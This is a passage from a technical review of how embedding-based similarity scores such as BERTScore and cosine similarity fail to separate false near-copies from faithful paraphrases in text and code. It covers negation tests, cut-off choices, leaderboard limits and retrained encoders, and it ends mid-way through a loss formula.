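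### Cutting the end off a summary

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran lenient tests on BERTScore and other metrics from the same period. For translation and summarisation, they took items with at least two good human texts, used one as the candidate and the rest as references, and recorded the average score. Then they damaged the candidates in one way at a time, by cutting words off the end, negating sentences, reordering sentences, or replacing some sentences with irrelevant ones. A metric fails if the damaged candidates don't average a lower score than the intact ones, or if heavier damage doesn't lower the average further.

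BERTScore passed most of these tests, including the one with negated sentences, but it failed on truncated summaries. The data covered 100 news articles, each with one candidate summary and ten reference summaries. Cutting off the end of the candidate removed information and often left a sentence unfinished, yet precision rose and F1 did not fall.

He et al. suspect that the openings of different summaries of one article resemble each other more than the endings do. If so, cutting off the end of a summary could raise its score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the candidate and the reference have ten word pieces each. The first five match at 0.9 and the last five at 0.6, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Deleting the candidate's last five pieces raises precision to 0.9, because only the well-matched pieces remain. The best matches for the reference's last five pieces are now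 weaker, say 0.5, so recall falls to 0.70. F1 rises to 0.79.

They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. But recall failed a test in which the candidate was just a copy of the source text.

Passing these tests is also weak evidence that a score can grade answers. A score passes the negation test if negated answers lose a hundredth of a point on average, even if correct paraphrases lose a tenth. BLEU passed every test on translations, but He and colleagues point out that it agrees less well with human ratings than the newer scores do.

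### A false near-copy against a true rewrite

FOF-Bench (Adeola, 2026) makes the stricter comparison. It has 83,263 triplets, each with an original passage of about 116 words, a rewrite that keeps its facts, and a near-copy with one fact or logical relation changed. The originals come from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and a set of reasoning exercises. A language model wrote both variants. For the near-copies, it was instructed to make one subtle change, such as replacing a name or number or reversing cause and effect, and to leave the rest alone.

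In one triplet, the original sentence is about the energy that charged particles lose while moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy only replaces "magnesium" with "beryllium". The rewrite keeps "magnesium" but lengthens the sentence from 18 words to 39.

Adeola embedded the 8,327 test triplets with F2LLM-v2-80M, a small general-purpose embedding model. In 99.58% of them, the false near-copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was. The near-copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. The AUROC was 0.007, which means the score almost always ranked false texts above true ones. If the originals were reference answers, a cut-off of 0.9 would accept a typical false near-copy and reject a typical faithful rewrite.

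Length accounts for part of the gap. The rewrites average 574 words, about five times as long as the originals, while the near-copies are almost exactly as long as the originals. The near-copies scored 0.119 higher on average than the rewrites with the least expansion (under 3.56 times), and 0.217 higher than those with the most (6.7 times or more). Even the group with the least expansion contains rewrites much longer than the original, so 99.58% is not an estimate of the error rate for paraphrases of normal length.

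The labels are uncertain too, because nobody systematically checked that the rewrites were faithful. For example, the magnesium rewrite adds that the calculations are "comprehensive" and that the particles travel in "close proximity" to the surface.

Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an older test on single sentences gave the same order. In *COSTRA 1.0* (2019), a collection of sentences rewritten in many ways, paraphrases had an average cosine of 0.827 with the original, compared with 0.902 for sentences with the opposite meaning. Across the kinds of rewrite, average cosine correlated at 0.934 with a simple measure of how many characters would have to change. The embeddings came from LASER, a much older model, so the two tests together suggest that the problem has persisted across several generations of embedding models.

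Adeola then retrained F2LLM on 66,610 of the triplets, using each near-copy as a hard negative. The share of test triplets in which the rewrite scored higher rose from 0.42% to 29.37%. Rewrites now had a higher average cosine than near-copies (0.982 versus 0.950), even though the near-copy still scored higher in about 70% of triplets. This can happen if retraining greatly lowers the scores of a minority of near-copies and leaves most near-copies scoring slightly higher than their rewrites.

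Retraining also made the model worse at tasks in which one text legitimately leaves things out. Adeola trained classifiers to tell from the embeddings of two sentences whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their accuracy fell from 71% with the original model to 53% with the retrained one. For news summaries, the correlation between a summary's cosine similarity to its source article and experts' ratings of its factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

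The retrained model gave misleading scores to two summaries of football articles. Experts gave one summary full marks for consistency, but its cosine similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after retraining, apparently because it omitted details from the article. The other combined real names from an article about Liverpool with corrupted claims about drug use, and its cosine similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89. A grader built on the retrained model would probably penalise short correct answers when the reference is long, and it could still accept a wrong answer that contains the right names.

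### Opposites in text and in code

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared 18 measures on altered text and altered programs. The texts were short descriptions of programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. A software tool replaced words with synonyms, added or removed a negation, or replaced words with antonyms. People then rated a sample of 163 pairs from each category. These are some of the average scores against the original text:

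| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
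| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The single-embedding models (the top four rows) easily detect unrelated text, but three of them score a negated sentence above one reworded with synonyms, and OpenAI's model scores the two almost equally. The top row is the network used in the *SemScore* paper, where its scores ranked twelve language models in nearly the same order as human raters did. Similarity scores can evidently rank models much as people do and still rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

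Antonyms give a milder result. Three of the four single-embedding models score them below synonyms, as they should.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the embeddings, because the synonym versions changed more words. In the row for weighted word counts, the cosine is 0.37 for synonyms and 0.77 for negation, so the negated sentences shared much more wording with the originals. A fair test would vary wording and meaning separately. Other researchers have built such a test, with a matched two-by-two design, and have also trained embedding models on negation.

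For code, Nikiema and colleagues changed single operators in working programs, for example a plus to a minus or "greater than" to "less than or equal". They ran each program's test cases to confirm that the change altered its behaviour. The paper's best-known figure, that some embedding methods rated opposites as similar up to 99.9% of the time, comes from testing CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code and its comments, on these programs.

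CodeBERT's average cosine for the altered programs was 0.999, so the 99.9% may be this average written as a percentage, not an error rate. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, an average that high still implies that at least 99% of the altered programs scored above 0.8. But programs for entirely different tasks averaged 0.966, which implies that at least four fifths of them would pass the same cut-off. CodeBERT's fault is therefore more basic than confusing opposites, because it gives almost any two programs a cosine near 1.

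The paper also gives a false positive rate of 96.2% for text, averaged over negated, antonym, shuffled and unrelated pairs. This rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, where the single-embedding models average between 0.03 and 0.17 on unrelated text.

GPT-4o separated the categories better but not perfectly, giving altered programs an average of 0.62 and harmless edits 0.97. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes Dristi and Dwyer's benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, on which scores from a version of BERTScore for code rose and fell with surface similarity.

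### Whether another distance would help

Nikiema and colleagues argue that much of the failure on code comes from the cosine and not from the embeddings. They report that Euclidean (straight-line) distance improves results by 24–66% on the same CodeBERT vectors. If the vectors have length 1, however, it can't change any ranking:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The distance decreases as the cosine increases. A cosine of 0.98 always corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and 0.92 to 0.4. Ranking answers by either measure therefore gives the same order, and every cut-off on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

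For text, the paper describes the vectors as normalised, meaning scaled to length 1. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine made almost no difference to the text results. The reported scores for opposites went up slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93 for negated sentences with one model. The paper's dot products went up by the same amount. For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, so something else must differ between the calculations.

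For code, the evidence conflicts on whether the vectors have length 1. Nikiema and colleagues suggest that the cosine discards useful information about vector length, which would require lengths other than 1. But their dot products equal their cosines to three decimals, which happens only at length 1 or after some rescaling. Raw CodeBERT vectors are much longer. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) found an average dot product of about 339 and an average cosine of 0.9988 between CodeBERT vectors, which implies lengths of around 18.

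The question of normalisation turns out not to matter much, because the reported improvement isn't one. The Euclidean scores below are similarities, so higher means closer:

| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit, same behaviour | 0.998 | 0.688 | −31% |
| Same task, different language | 0.992 | 0.595 | −40% |
| Small edit, different behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 | −24% |
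| Different tasks | 0.966 | 0.331 | −66% |

The "24–66%" is how far scores fell for pairs that should score low. Scores also fell for equivalent pairs, and they fell more for harmless edits (31%) than for edits that broke the program (24%). The four categories are in the same order in both columns, with the broken programs scoring highest. Their lead over the harmless edits grew from 0.001 to 0.070. GraphCodeBERT, a related network, gives the same order under both measures.

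If the vectors differed in length, the two measures could rank some individual pairs differently, and the averages could hide this. Still, nothing here suggests that replacing cosine with Euclidean distance would catch more wrong answers. Euclidean scores spread over a wider range, which makes a cut-off easier to read but not more accurate. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* repeats, without this qualification, the conclusion that the choice between the two measures significantly affects what the scores mean.

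### Damage in six steps

A test with only a right and a wrong version can't show whether a score follows the severity of an error. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, therefore had language models damage reference texts to six levels. For question answering in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, the levels were:

| Level | Change to the reference answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase with the same meaning |
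| 1 | Simpler or vaguer wording, still true |
| 2 | A specific detail left out |
| 3 | One name, place or date replaced by a plausible wrong one |
| 4 | The main subject or object replaced by something clearly wrong |
| 5 | A fluent answer that is completely false |

In one example from the instructions, about the capital of Slovakia, the reference answer is Bratislava and the level 3 answer is Košice, another Slovak city. A good score should fall steadily from level 0 to level 5. Eigler and colleagues measured this trend with Spearman's ρ.

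Level 0 of the scale changes the words but keeps the meaning, while level 3 may change only one name in an otherwise identical sentence. A score that follows wording will often rate level 3 above level 0, which lowers its correlation with the levels. On MOCHA, an English reading-comprehension dataset, the correlation for BERTScore with an English network was only 0.29 to 0.40, depending on which model made the changes and how the researchers prompted it. chrF, which counts shared character sequences and uses no neural network, reached 0.26 to 0.40 in one typical setting.

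Both scores correlated more strongly with human ratings of other answers to the MOCHA questions (0.54 each), so deliberate damage was harder to detect with them than the faults people had marked down. In English-to-Czech translation, however, the same version of BERTScore correlated more strongly with damage levels (0.24 to 0.42) than with human ratings (0.20).

Eigler and colleagues tested whether the damage could replace human ratings. They ranked 28 variants of seven scores by how well each tracked the damage and by how well each agreed with people, then correlated the two rankings. For Czech questions in the original language, the correlation reached 0.96 with the best generator. Across generators and prompts, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.87 for MOCHA, and it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. An evaluator would need some human ratings to establish that such a test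 works for a task before using it in place of them.

### Why one changed word moves the score so little

Ordinary training puts little pressure on an embedding model to separate texts by a single fact. The contrastive loss shows why. Take the 0.05 that Adeola used for τ and the original model's average cosine of 0.827 for a faithful rewrite. If the only negative is a document on another subject with a cosine of, say, 0.3, the loss is

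log(1 + exp((0.3 − 0.827)/0.05)) < 0.0001

The loss is practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from this pair. If the negative were instead a near-copy with a similarity of 0.992, the loss would be log(1 + exp(0.165/0.05)), or about 3.3. Such a negative would change the model a lot, but random batches rarely contain one. A model can therefore finish training with a very low loss and still rank near-copies above paraphrases. Training pairs labeled as matches that share only a topic make this worse, because they train the model to ignore factual differences.

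The way a network reduces a text to one vector also affects how much a changed word lowers the similarity. In an invented example, the network averages the vectors of all word pieces, the average has length 0.5, and changing one word moves that word's vector by 1 at a right angle to the average. In a text of 10 pieces, the average moves by 0.1 and the cosine between old and new is 0.98. In a text of 150 pieces, it moves by 0.0067 and the cosine is 0.9999. The text is 15 times as long, but the drop in cosine is more than 200 times smaller, because it shrinks roughly with the square of the length. In a real network, the changed word also shifts the vectors around it.

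Averaging can't be the only cause. Adeola chose F2LLM partly because it takes a single vector from the end of the text, where a small change might be less diluted, but it still ranked the near-copies first almost every time.

Negating a long sentence can change its embedding less than a harmless rewording does. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) edited a 44-word sentence from a US government notice, which said that additional funding "may be available" for grants to Fulbright scholars. Adding two words to make it "may very well be available" hardly alters the meaning, and the cosine with the original was 0.96. Adding one word to make it "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98. This is a single example, but it matches the results of the larger tests.

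The embeddings in this example came from SONAR, a model that can also turn an embedding back into text, which shows what the embedding contains. When Kersting and colleagues decoded the embedding of a sentence about a restaurant with terrible food and slow service, the output still described terrible food and slow service. The decoded embedding of a favourable review described excellent food and prompt service. The embeddings therefore recorded the difference between good and bad, but cosine similarity can still give such a difference little weight.

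Their experiment with random noise suggests that small changes to an embedding are especially likely to alter exact figures. They took a sentence from an official cost estimate, which gave a range of "$7.7 to $87 million", and shifted its embedding slightly in ten random directions. All ten decoded sentences kept the subject, the main estimate of $29 million and most of the wording, but got the range wrong, with versions such as $77–$87 million and $7,700 to $8,700. Some of these mistakes may come from the decoder rather than the noise. If the noise did cause them, sentences with quite different figures lie very close together in the embedding space, and a similarity score will barely distinguish them.

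### How often such errors occur

The result of a constructed test can depend on whether the right or the wrong text keeps the original wording. In FOF-Bench, the wrong text keeps it. In a test by Kersting and colleagues on US federal regulations, the correct versions changed only a few words, while the false ones contradicted or distorted the original sentence more freely. Plain cosine similarity did well there, with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.007 in FOF-Bench. The embedding models and procedures also differed, but the gap is about what one would expect if the score depended mostly on wording.

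Adeola's results contain a similar case. On pairs of short sentences that people had written for a test of logical inference, the original F2LLM gave an average cosine of 0.52 when the first sentence implied the second and 0.30 when the second contradicted the first. The contradictions, which were not near-copies of the first sentences, correctly scored lower on average.

How badly a similarity score fails in practice therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.007 against near-copies and 0.92 against all other wrong answers. If near-copies make up a share q of the wrong answers, the overall AUROC is

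0.007q + 0.92(1 − q)

With q at 5%, this is 0.87, which many evaluators would accept. With q at 50%, it is 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The tests estimate the first two numbers, at least for their own texts and models, but they can't estimate q because the tester writes every error deliberately. He et al. acknowledge this limit and say their synthetic data does not cover real errors well.

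In code, near-copies that behave differently are common. Developers often repair a vulnerability by changing a line or two, so the vulnerable and fixed versions share nearly all their text. Farhad and Dass compared real functions from before and after a security fix, and the CodeBERT embeddings of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.9988.

For answers in ordinary language, q probably varies by task. A model that recites a standard explanation but gets one dose or date wrong produces a near-copy of the reference, while a model that misunderstands the question usually produces something quite different. Estimating q requires wrong answers that were not made by editing the reference. Even collections of fluent model-written falsehoods, such as the HaluEval benchmark, only partly meet this requirement.

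## Which embedding model and which cut-off

In most of the near-copy tests, the wrong text kept nearly all the words of the original and the right text replaced many of them. A poor result could therefore mean that a model's embeddings don't capture the change of meaning, or only that they respond more strongly to wording. This matters when choosing a model, because one that only responds more strongly to wording can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they share about as many words with the reference, while one that doesn't capture the change of meaning can't distinguish them at all. Frias separated the two explanations in an audit of similarity cut-offs in shipped software.

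### Wording and meaning in a two-by-two design

People usually reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word, but they restate it by writing a new sentence. Frias measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. Natural reversals had an average index of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements averaged about 0.06. If a tester uses the reversals as wrong texts and the restatements as right ones, any score that rises with word overlap will rank the wrong texts above the right ones.

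The sentences and scores below are invented. The reference is "Stop the drug if the patient reports chest pain."

| | Much shared wording (Jaccard 0.78) | Little shared wording (Jaccard 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Stop the drug if the patient mentions chest pain." 0.95 | "Anyone with a painful chest should come off this medicine." 0.75 |
| Opposite meaning | "Continue the drug if the patient reports chest pain." 0.88 | "A painful chest is no reason to come off this medicine." 0.60 |

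A simple test compares the bottom left cell with the top right. The wrong text scores 0.88 and the right text scores 0.75, so AUROC is 0 and the model appears to rank answers backwards. Within each column, however, the right text scores higher and AUROC is 1.

Frias filled all four cells for each of 20 original texts. Half tested whether two hypotheses were the same, and half tested whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint, giving 10 pairs per cell for each task and 80 pairs in total. To keep the test fair, Frias balanced word overlap between right and wrong texts without using any embedding model. An earlier handwritten set had overlaps of 0.721 and 0.520 in groups that were supposed to match.

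Running only the simple comparison on these pairs gave an AUROC of exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of model configuration and task, and never more than 0.040. Every configuration looked inverted, including some that did well in the balanced comparison. (Adeola's 0.007 came from a comparison of the same shape.)

The pattern also misled Frias, and for a while the study's main claim was that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did. This held in all 180 cases, by factors of 2.6 to 10.3, but when word overlap was equal, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

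### What nine configurations could tell apart

The nine configurations came from seven embedding models, two of which ran with more than one prefix or vector length. With word overlap held constant, AUROC for distinguishing meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. With meaning held constant, AUROC for distinguishing wording ranged from 0.975 to 1.000. The AUROC for wording depends partly on the gap between the two levels of overlap. It fell to between 0.62 and 0.93 when Frias compared texts whose Jaccard indices differed by only 0.08 to 0.16.

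For grading, the most relevant comparison is between a reversal and a paraphrase that both share about 72% of their words with the original. The best two models, from the BGE and mxbai families, reached 0.900 and 0.895 on hypotheses, and 0.790 and 0.820 on constraints. Embeddings can therefore distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase, contrary to what the simple test suggests. But each figure comes from ten texts against ten, and the 95% interval for the 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, so this comparison can separate a good model from a useless one but can't rank the good ones.

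One configuration, taken from a production system, used nomic-embed-text with vectors shortened to 256 numbers. It scored 0.535 and 0.440 for meaning, which is about as good as guessing. Restoring the full vectors and changing the prefix gave 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening probably didn't cause the low scores, and a much better model was available for the same effort.

### One cut-off for every answer

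In the invented table, any cut-off between 0.88 and 0.95 separates the correct text from the incorrect one in the left column, and any between 0.60 and 0.75 does so in the right column, so no single cut-off works for both. A cut-off of 0.8 accepts both texts in the left column and rejects both in the right, so it sorts them purely by wording.

Frias found the same problem in real scores. Between texts with high and low overlap, the best cut-off moved by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using one cut-off for all of them cost 0.05 to 0.15 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right texts accepted and the share of wrong texts rejected. (Accepting everything gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.)

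Software developers use very different cut-offs. Frias opened 11 of 36 candidate programs and found 9 that compared cosine similarity with a fixed cut-off, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Five such cut-offs, tested with nine configurations on two tasks, gave 90 balanced accuracies between 0.450 and 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

At its default cut-off of 0.8, LlamaIndex's answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong texts, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right texts only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are right. Even with both the lowest false acceptance rate and the largest gap, an answer that passes has a 77% chance of being right, compared with 70% without grading. These texts were short hypotheses and instructions written to include many reversals, so the rates for ordinary answers may be better.

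The production system compared the embedding of each rewritten instruction with that of the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

The cut-off was clearly too low. The changed instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the 15 faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so the check could not have flagged any of the 71 texts. But a higher cut-off would barely have helped. Even when Frias chose the best value using the test texts themselves, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58.

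AUROC varied with the kind of change. For negations, it was 0.433 and 0.442 in the two sets of instructions, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.160 and 0.067 for altered quantities or units, and 0.000 and 0.125 for "must" weakened to "should". Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but wrong figures may be a bigger problem when grading medical or financial answers.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

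Frias tried three fixes for the production check. The results are for two sets of instructions written in separate sessions, and 0.5 is chance level in every row.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the embedding model with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Take word overlap into account along with the cosine | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a cross-encoder trained to detect contradiction | 0.831 | 0.533 |

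In the first row, mxbai did no better than chance, although it was one of the two best models at matched overlap. This is because in naturally written instructions, the wrong versions keep more of the original wording than the right ones do. The simple test gives a wrong picture of what the embeddings contain, but it can still predict how a grader will behave on inputs with the same pattern of overlap. A better model helps only if right and wrong answers overlap with the reference to a similar degree.

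The second repair used a logistic regression on the cosine and the Jaccard index, fitted on the balanced pairs. Frias had predicted that it would pass, but it failed because the link between wording and meaning was different in the second set. Faithful rewrites there had Jaccard indices from 0.06 to 0.79, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 in the first. The 0.750 was not strong evidence, since the first set contained only five faithful rewrites.

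A different pipeline in the audit mapped embeddings into hyperbolic space and ranked texts by distance there. For vectors u and v of length 1 and a curvature constant c, that distance is

d = (1/√c) · arcosh( 1 + ½ sinh²(2√c) · ‖u − v‖² )

Only ‖u − v‖ varies, so d always increases with Euclidean distance and the ranking can't change. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance fails for the same reason.

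The study is small. One annotator labelled the texts, one language model generated them in one style, and the second set came from a separate session rather than an independent person. Only one production system went through the full audit. The balanced design seems more likely to last than any individual figure.

### Why 0.8 means different things under different models

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared several sentences with "Global warming is real." They used all-mpnet-base-v2, the network from the *SemScore* paper, and a version called HedgeMPNet that they had trained further on negation:

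| Sentence | all-mpnet-base-v2 | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A doubtful version, on which the evidence is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

With the first network, a cut-off of 0.8 passes the hoax and fails the sentence that agrees with the reference. With the second, it does the opposite. A cut-off chosen for one model therefore can't be reused for another, even a retrained version of the same network.

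Models also differ in how high they score unrelated texts. Some place all their embeddings in a narrow cone, so almost any two texts score high, as happened with CodeBERT on unrelated programs. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) found a more basic problem with using cosine similarity on networks of the BERT family. In one of them, Electra, two ways of reducing a sentence to a vector gave vectors almost at right angles to each other, yet both performed about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. The information lay in weighted combinations of the vectors' entries, whereas cosine similarity weights all entries alike. These networks were not trained for similarity, so the finding may apply less to models sold for that purpose.

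Newer training methods are meant to standardise the scale. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model whose loss includes the average squared dot product between unrelated texts. For random vectors of length 1 with d entries, that average is 1/d, so with 768 entries unrelated texts would typically score within about 0.04 of zero. The training also penalises matching pairs that score too low and hard negatives that score too high, to make the scores more usable with a cut-off. This makes a score near zero easier to interpret. But a wrong answer is usually on the right subject, and its score depends on which hard negatives were used in training.

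### Prefixes, vector length and text length

Many current models are designed to take a short instruction before each text. For search, EmbeddingGemma 2 uses one prefix for questions and another for documents, but for similarity it uses "task: sentence similarity" for both texts. This shared prefix is the natural choice for grading, because the reference and the candidate play the same role. The effect of the wording varies. In Frias's audit, two prefixes for e5 gave 0.85 and 0.87 on the same comparison, whereas OpenAI's model reached its 0.67 in *SEFORA* only with an introductory phrase.

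Developers can also train a model so that the first part of each vector works on its own, a method called Matryoshka representation learning. Schechter Vera and colleagues tested EmbeddingGemma 2 at four lengths on English benchmarks:

| Numbers kept | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 83.2 | 51.7 |
| 512 | 83.3 | 51.6 |
| 256 | 83.1 | 49.4 |
| 128 | 82.5 | 43.7 |

Shortening the embedding vectors hardly reduces the quality of similarity scores, but it saves a grader little storage, because the grader keeps one vector per reference answer rather than vectors for millions of documents. Shortening also changes the cosines, so a cut-off set on full vectors may no longer fit.

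Maximum input length is easier to overlook, but if the software cuts off longer texts at the limit, a mistake after that point can't affect the score. The limit is 2,048 tokens for the first EmbeddingGemma and for Google's gemini-embedding-001, while EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained on texts of up to 8,192. Published limits aren't always consistent. Microsoft gives 32,768 tokens for its Harrier models, but the leaderboard table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists 131,072 for the largest.

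Length also matters well below the limit. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. Both edits add one word, so the test holds the amount of rewording constant. For each type of edit, they plotted the cosine similarities between the edited and original sentences as a curve, called a concept separation curve, and calculated how much of the area the two curves share. An overlap of 0 means the model separates the two edits completely, and 1 means it doesn't separate them at all.

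For LaBSE, a multilingual model, the overlap was 0.36 on short English web sentences and 0.56 on English web sentences of all lengths. For GroNLP, a Dutch model, the corresponding figures on Dutch sentences were 0.09 and 0.29. Inserting one "not" evidently affects the embedding less when the text is longer, which is a problem for grading paragraphs.

The measure ignores direction, so a model that always put the negated sentence closer would also get an overlap of 0. Its random word insertions also often produce ungrammatical text. The result for an MPNet model is hard to believe. Its overlap was at least 0.95 on every set, and many one-word edits scored near −1. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to word positions like a hashing algorithm, but Nikiema and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.88 for negated sentences from a network of the same family. An error in loading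 the model or reducing its output to one vector seems more likely.

### Leaderboard rank as a guide

The usual way to compare embedding models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public leaderboard. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that MTEB fixes the datasets, task types and metrics so that developers can't each pick their own. The English version has 41 tasks, including search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity.

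Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, recorded the rankings on 14 October 2026. Ingot-8B-R3 led the English ranking with an average of 75.98, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B was fifth with 75.23. Microsoft's largest Harrier model led the multilingual ranking, and Microsoft reports its score as 74.3 over 131 tasks.

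Part of a high rank can come from preparation for the benchmark. According to Voxell's *Ingot-8B-R3*, the English leader is Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a routing system that picks an instruction for each task and a specialist module for each group of tasks. These additions raised the score by 0.75 points. Models also differ in how many of the benchmark's tasks they were trained on. Future AGI reports that 95% of the tasks were unseen for Qwen3-Embedding-8B but only 48% for QZhou-Embedding, which has a higher average score.

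One English task closely resembles grading against references. It scores machine-written summaries by their cosine similarity to human-written ones and correlates the scores with human ratings. Schechter Vera and colleagues list results for twelve models with under a billion parameters. The models' correlations on this task range from 0.27 to 0.38, and the model with the best overall average ranks second to last. In this small sample, the overall average does not predict performance on the summary task (Spearman's ρ = −0.03). Rank on sentence similarity is no better a predictor (ρ = −0.46), though twelve models are too few to distinguish that correlation from zero.

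The multilingual leaderboard also includes a test of near-copies, PAWS-X, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but only sometimes mean the same thing. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 56.4 out of 100 on it, compared with 96.5 at recognising duplicate questions. This gap is not visible in an average over 131 tasks.

Leaderboard scores also depend on the benchmark's exact wording. For *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the test texts. People rated samples of the results as mostly faithful. Eleven embedding models lost 8.4 points on average on English tasks, or 4.6 without the translations, and NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth. Within three model families, larger models scored higher but lost about as many points as smaller ones.

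Frank and Afli also measured how far each rewrite moved the embedding. For most kinds of rewriting, this distance correlated only weakly with the quality ratings (about −0.20), so embeddings often moved a lot even when people found the rewrite faithful. A grader that relies on them would therefore reject some correct answers because they are worded differently from the reference. The benchmark doesn't test how often a grader would accept wrong answers. F2LLM-v2-4B came first on the rewritten texts, but the much smaller F2LLM-v2-80M, from the same family, almost always gave Adeola's near-copies the higher score.

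A leaderboard is still useful for finding models that handle the right language and text length at an acceptable cost, but the evidence doesn't support using it to choose among them.

### Encoders trained to notice the difference

If ordinary training puts too little weight on small changes of meaning, one remedy is to add the missing negative examples. Truong and colleagues took 50,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation for each, using words such as "not" or "nobody", prefixes such as "un-", or words of opposite meaning. It also wrote two hedged versions of each, with words such as "probably". After filtering out versions that changed too much, they had 31,000 sentences, which gave 248,000 triplets. Each triplet contained an original sentence, a hedged version as the match and a negated version as the negative. A model trained on them should place "I will go to school"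 closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school".

HedgeMPNet improved on all four negation benchmarks:

| Benchmark | all-mpnet-base-v2 | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR, search with negated queries | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR, search that excludes something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot, similarity of negated sentences | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3, altered biomedical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
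| MTEB average, 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

On NevIR, a model must rank two documents correctly for each of two opposite queries, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original network scored far below that, presumably because it often ranked the same document first for both queries. Training improved its handling of negation but lowered its MTEB average by 1.7 points and its retrieval score by more than 7, so a leaderboard would rank the trained model below the original.

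HedgeMPNet addresses only part of the grading problem. The matches and negatives in its training data both keep most of the original wording, so it isn't trained to recognize correct answers phrased differently. The data also includes no wrong names or numbers. The model treats "probably" as harmless, which would be wrong when an answer must be definite. Gains on one negation benchmark may not carry over to another. An earlier model, NegMPNet, was trained on Cannot's training data and scored 69.4 on that benchmark, but it scored 46.8 on ExcluIR, below the untrained network and below chance.

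Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, came closer to what a grader needs. They wanted to detect unreliable answers by sampling a model repeatedly and measuring how far the samples agree, which requires deciding whether two answers to one question state the same fact. Off-the-shelf tools did this badly. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, a general embedding model gave the contradictory pairs an average cosine of 0.91. Cross-encoders trained on logical inference made the opposite error, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence saying the same.

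Their own encoder reads the question together with each answer and produces one vector for the two. For training, they sampled several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger model marked each one right or wrong against a reference. Two right answers to the same question form a match, and a wrong answer to that question is the negative. With s⁺ and s⁻ again standing for the similarities to the match and the negative, the loss is

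loss = max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.2)

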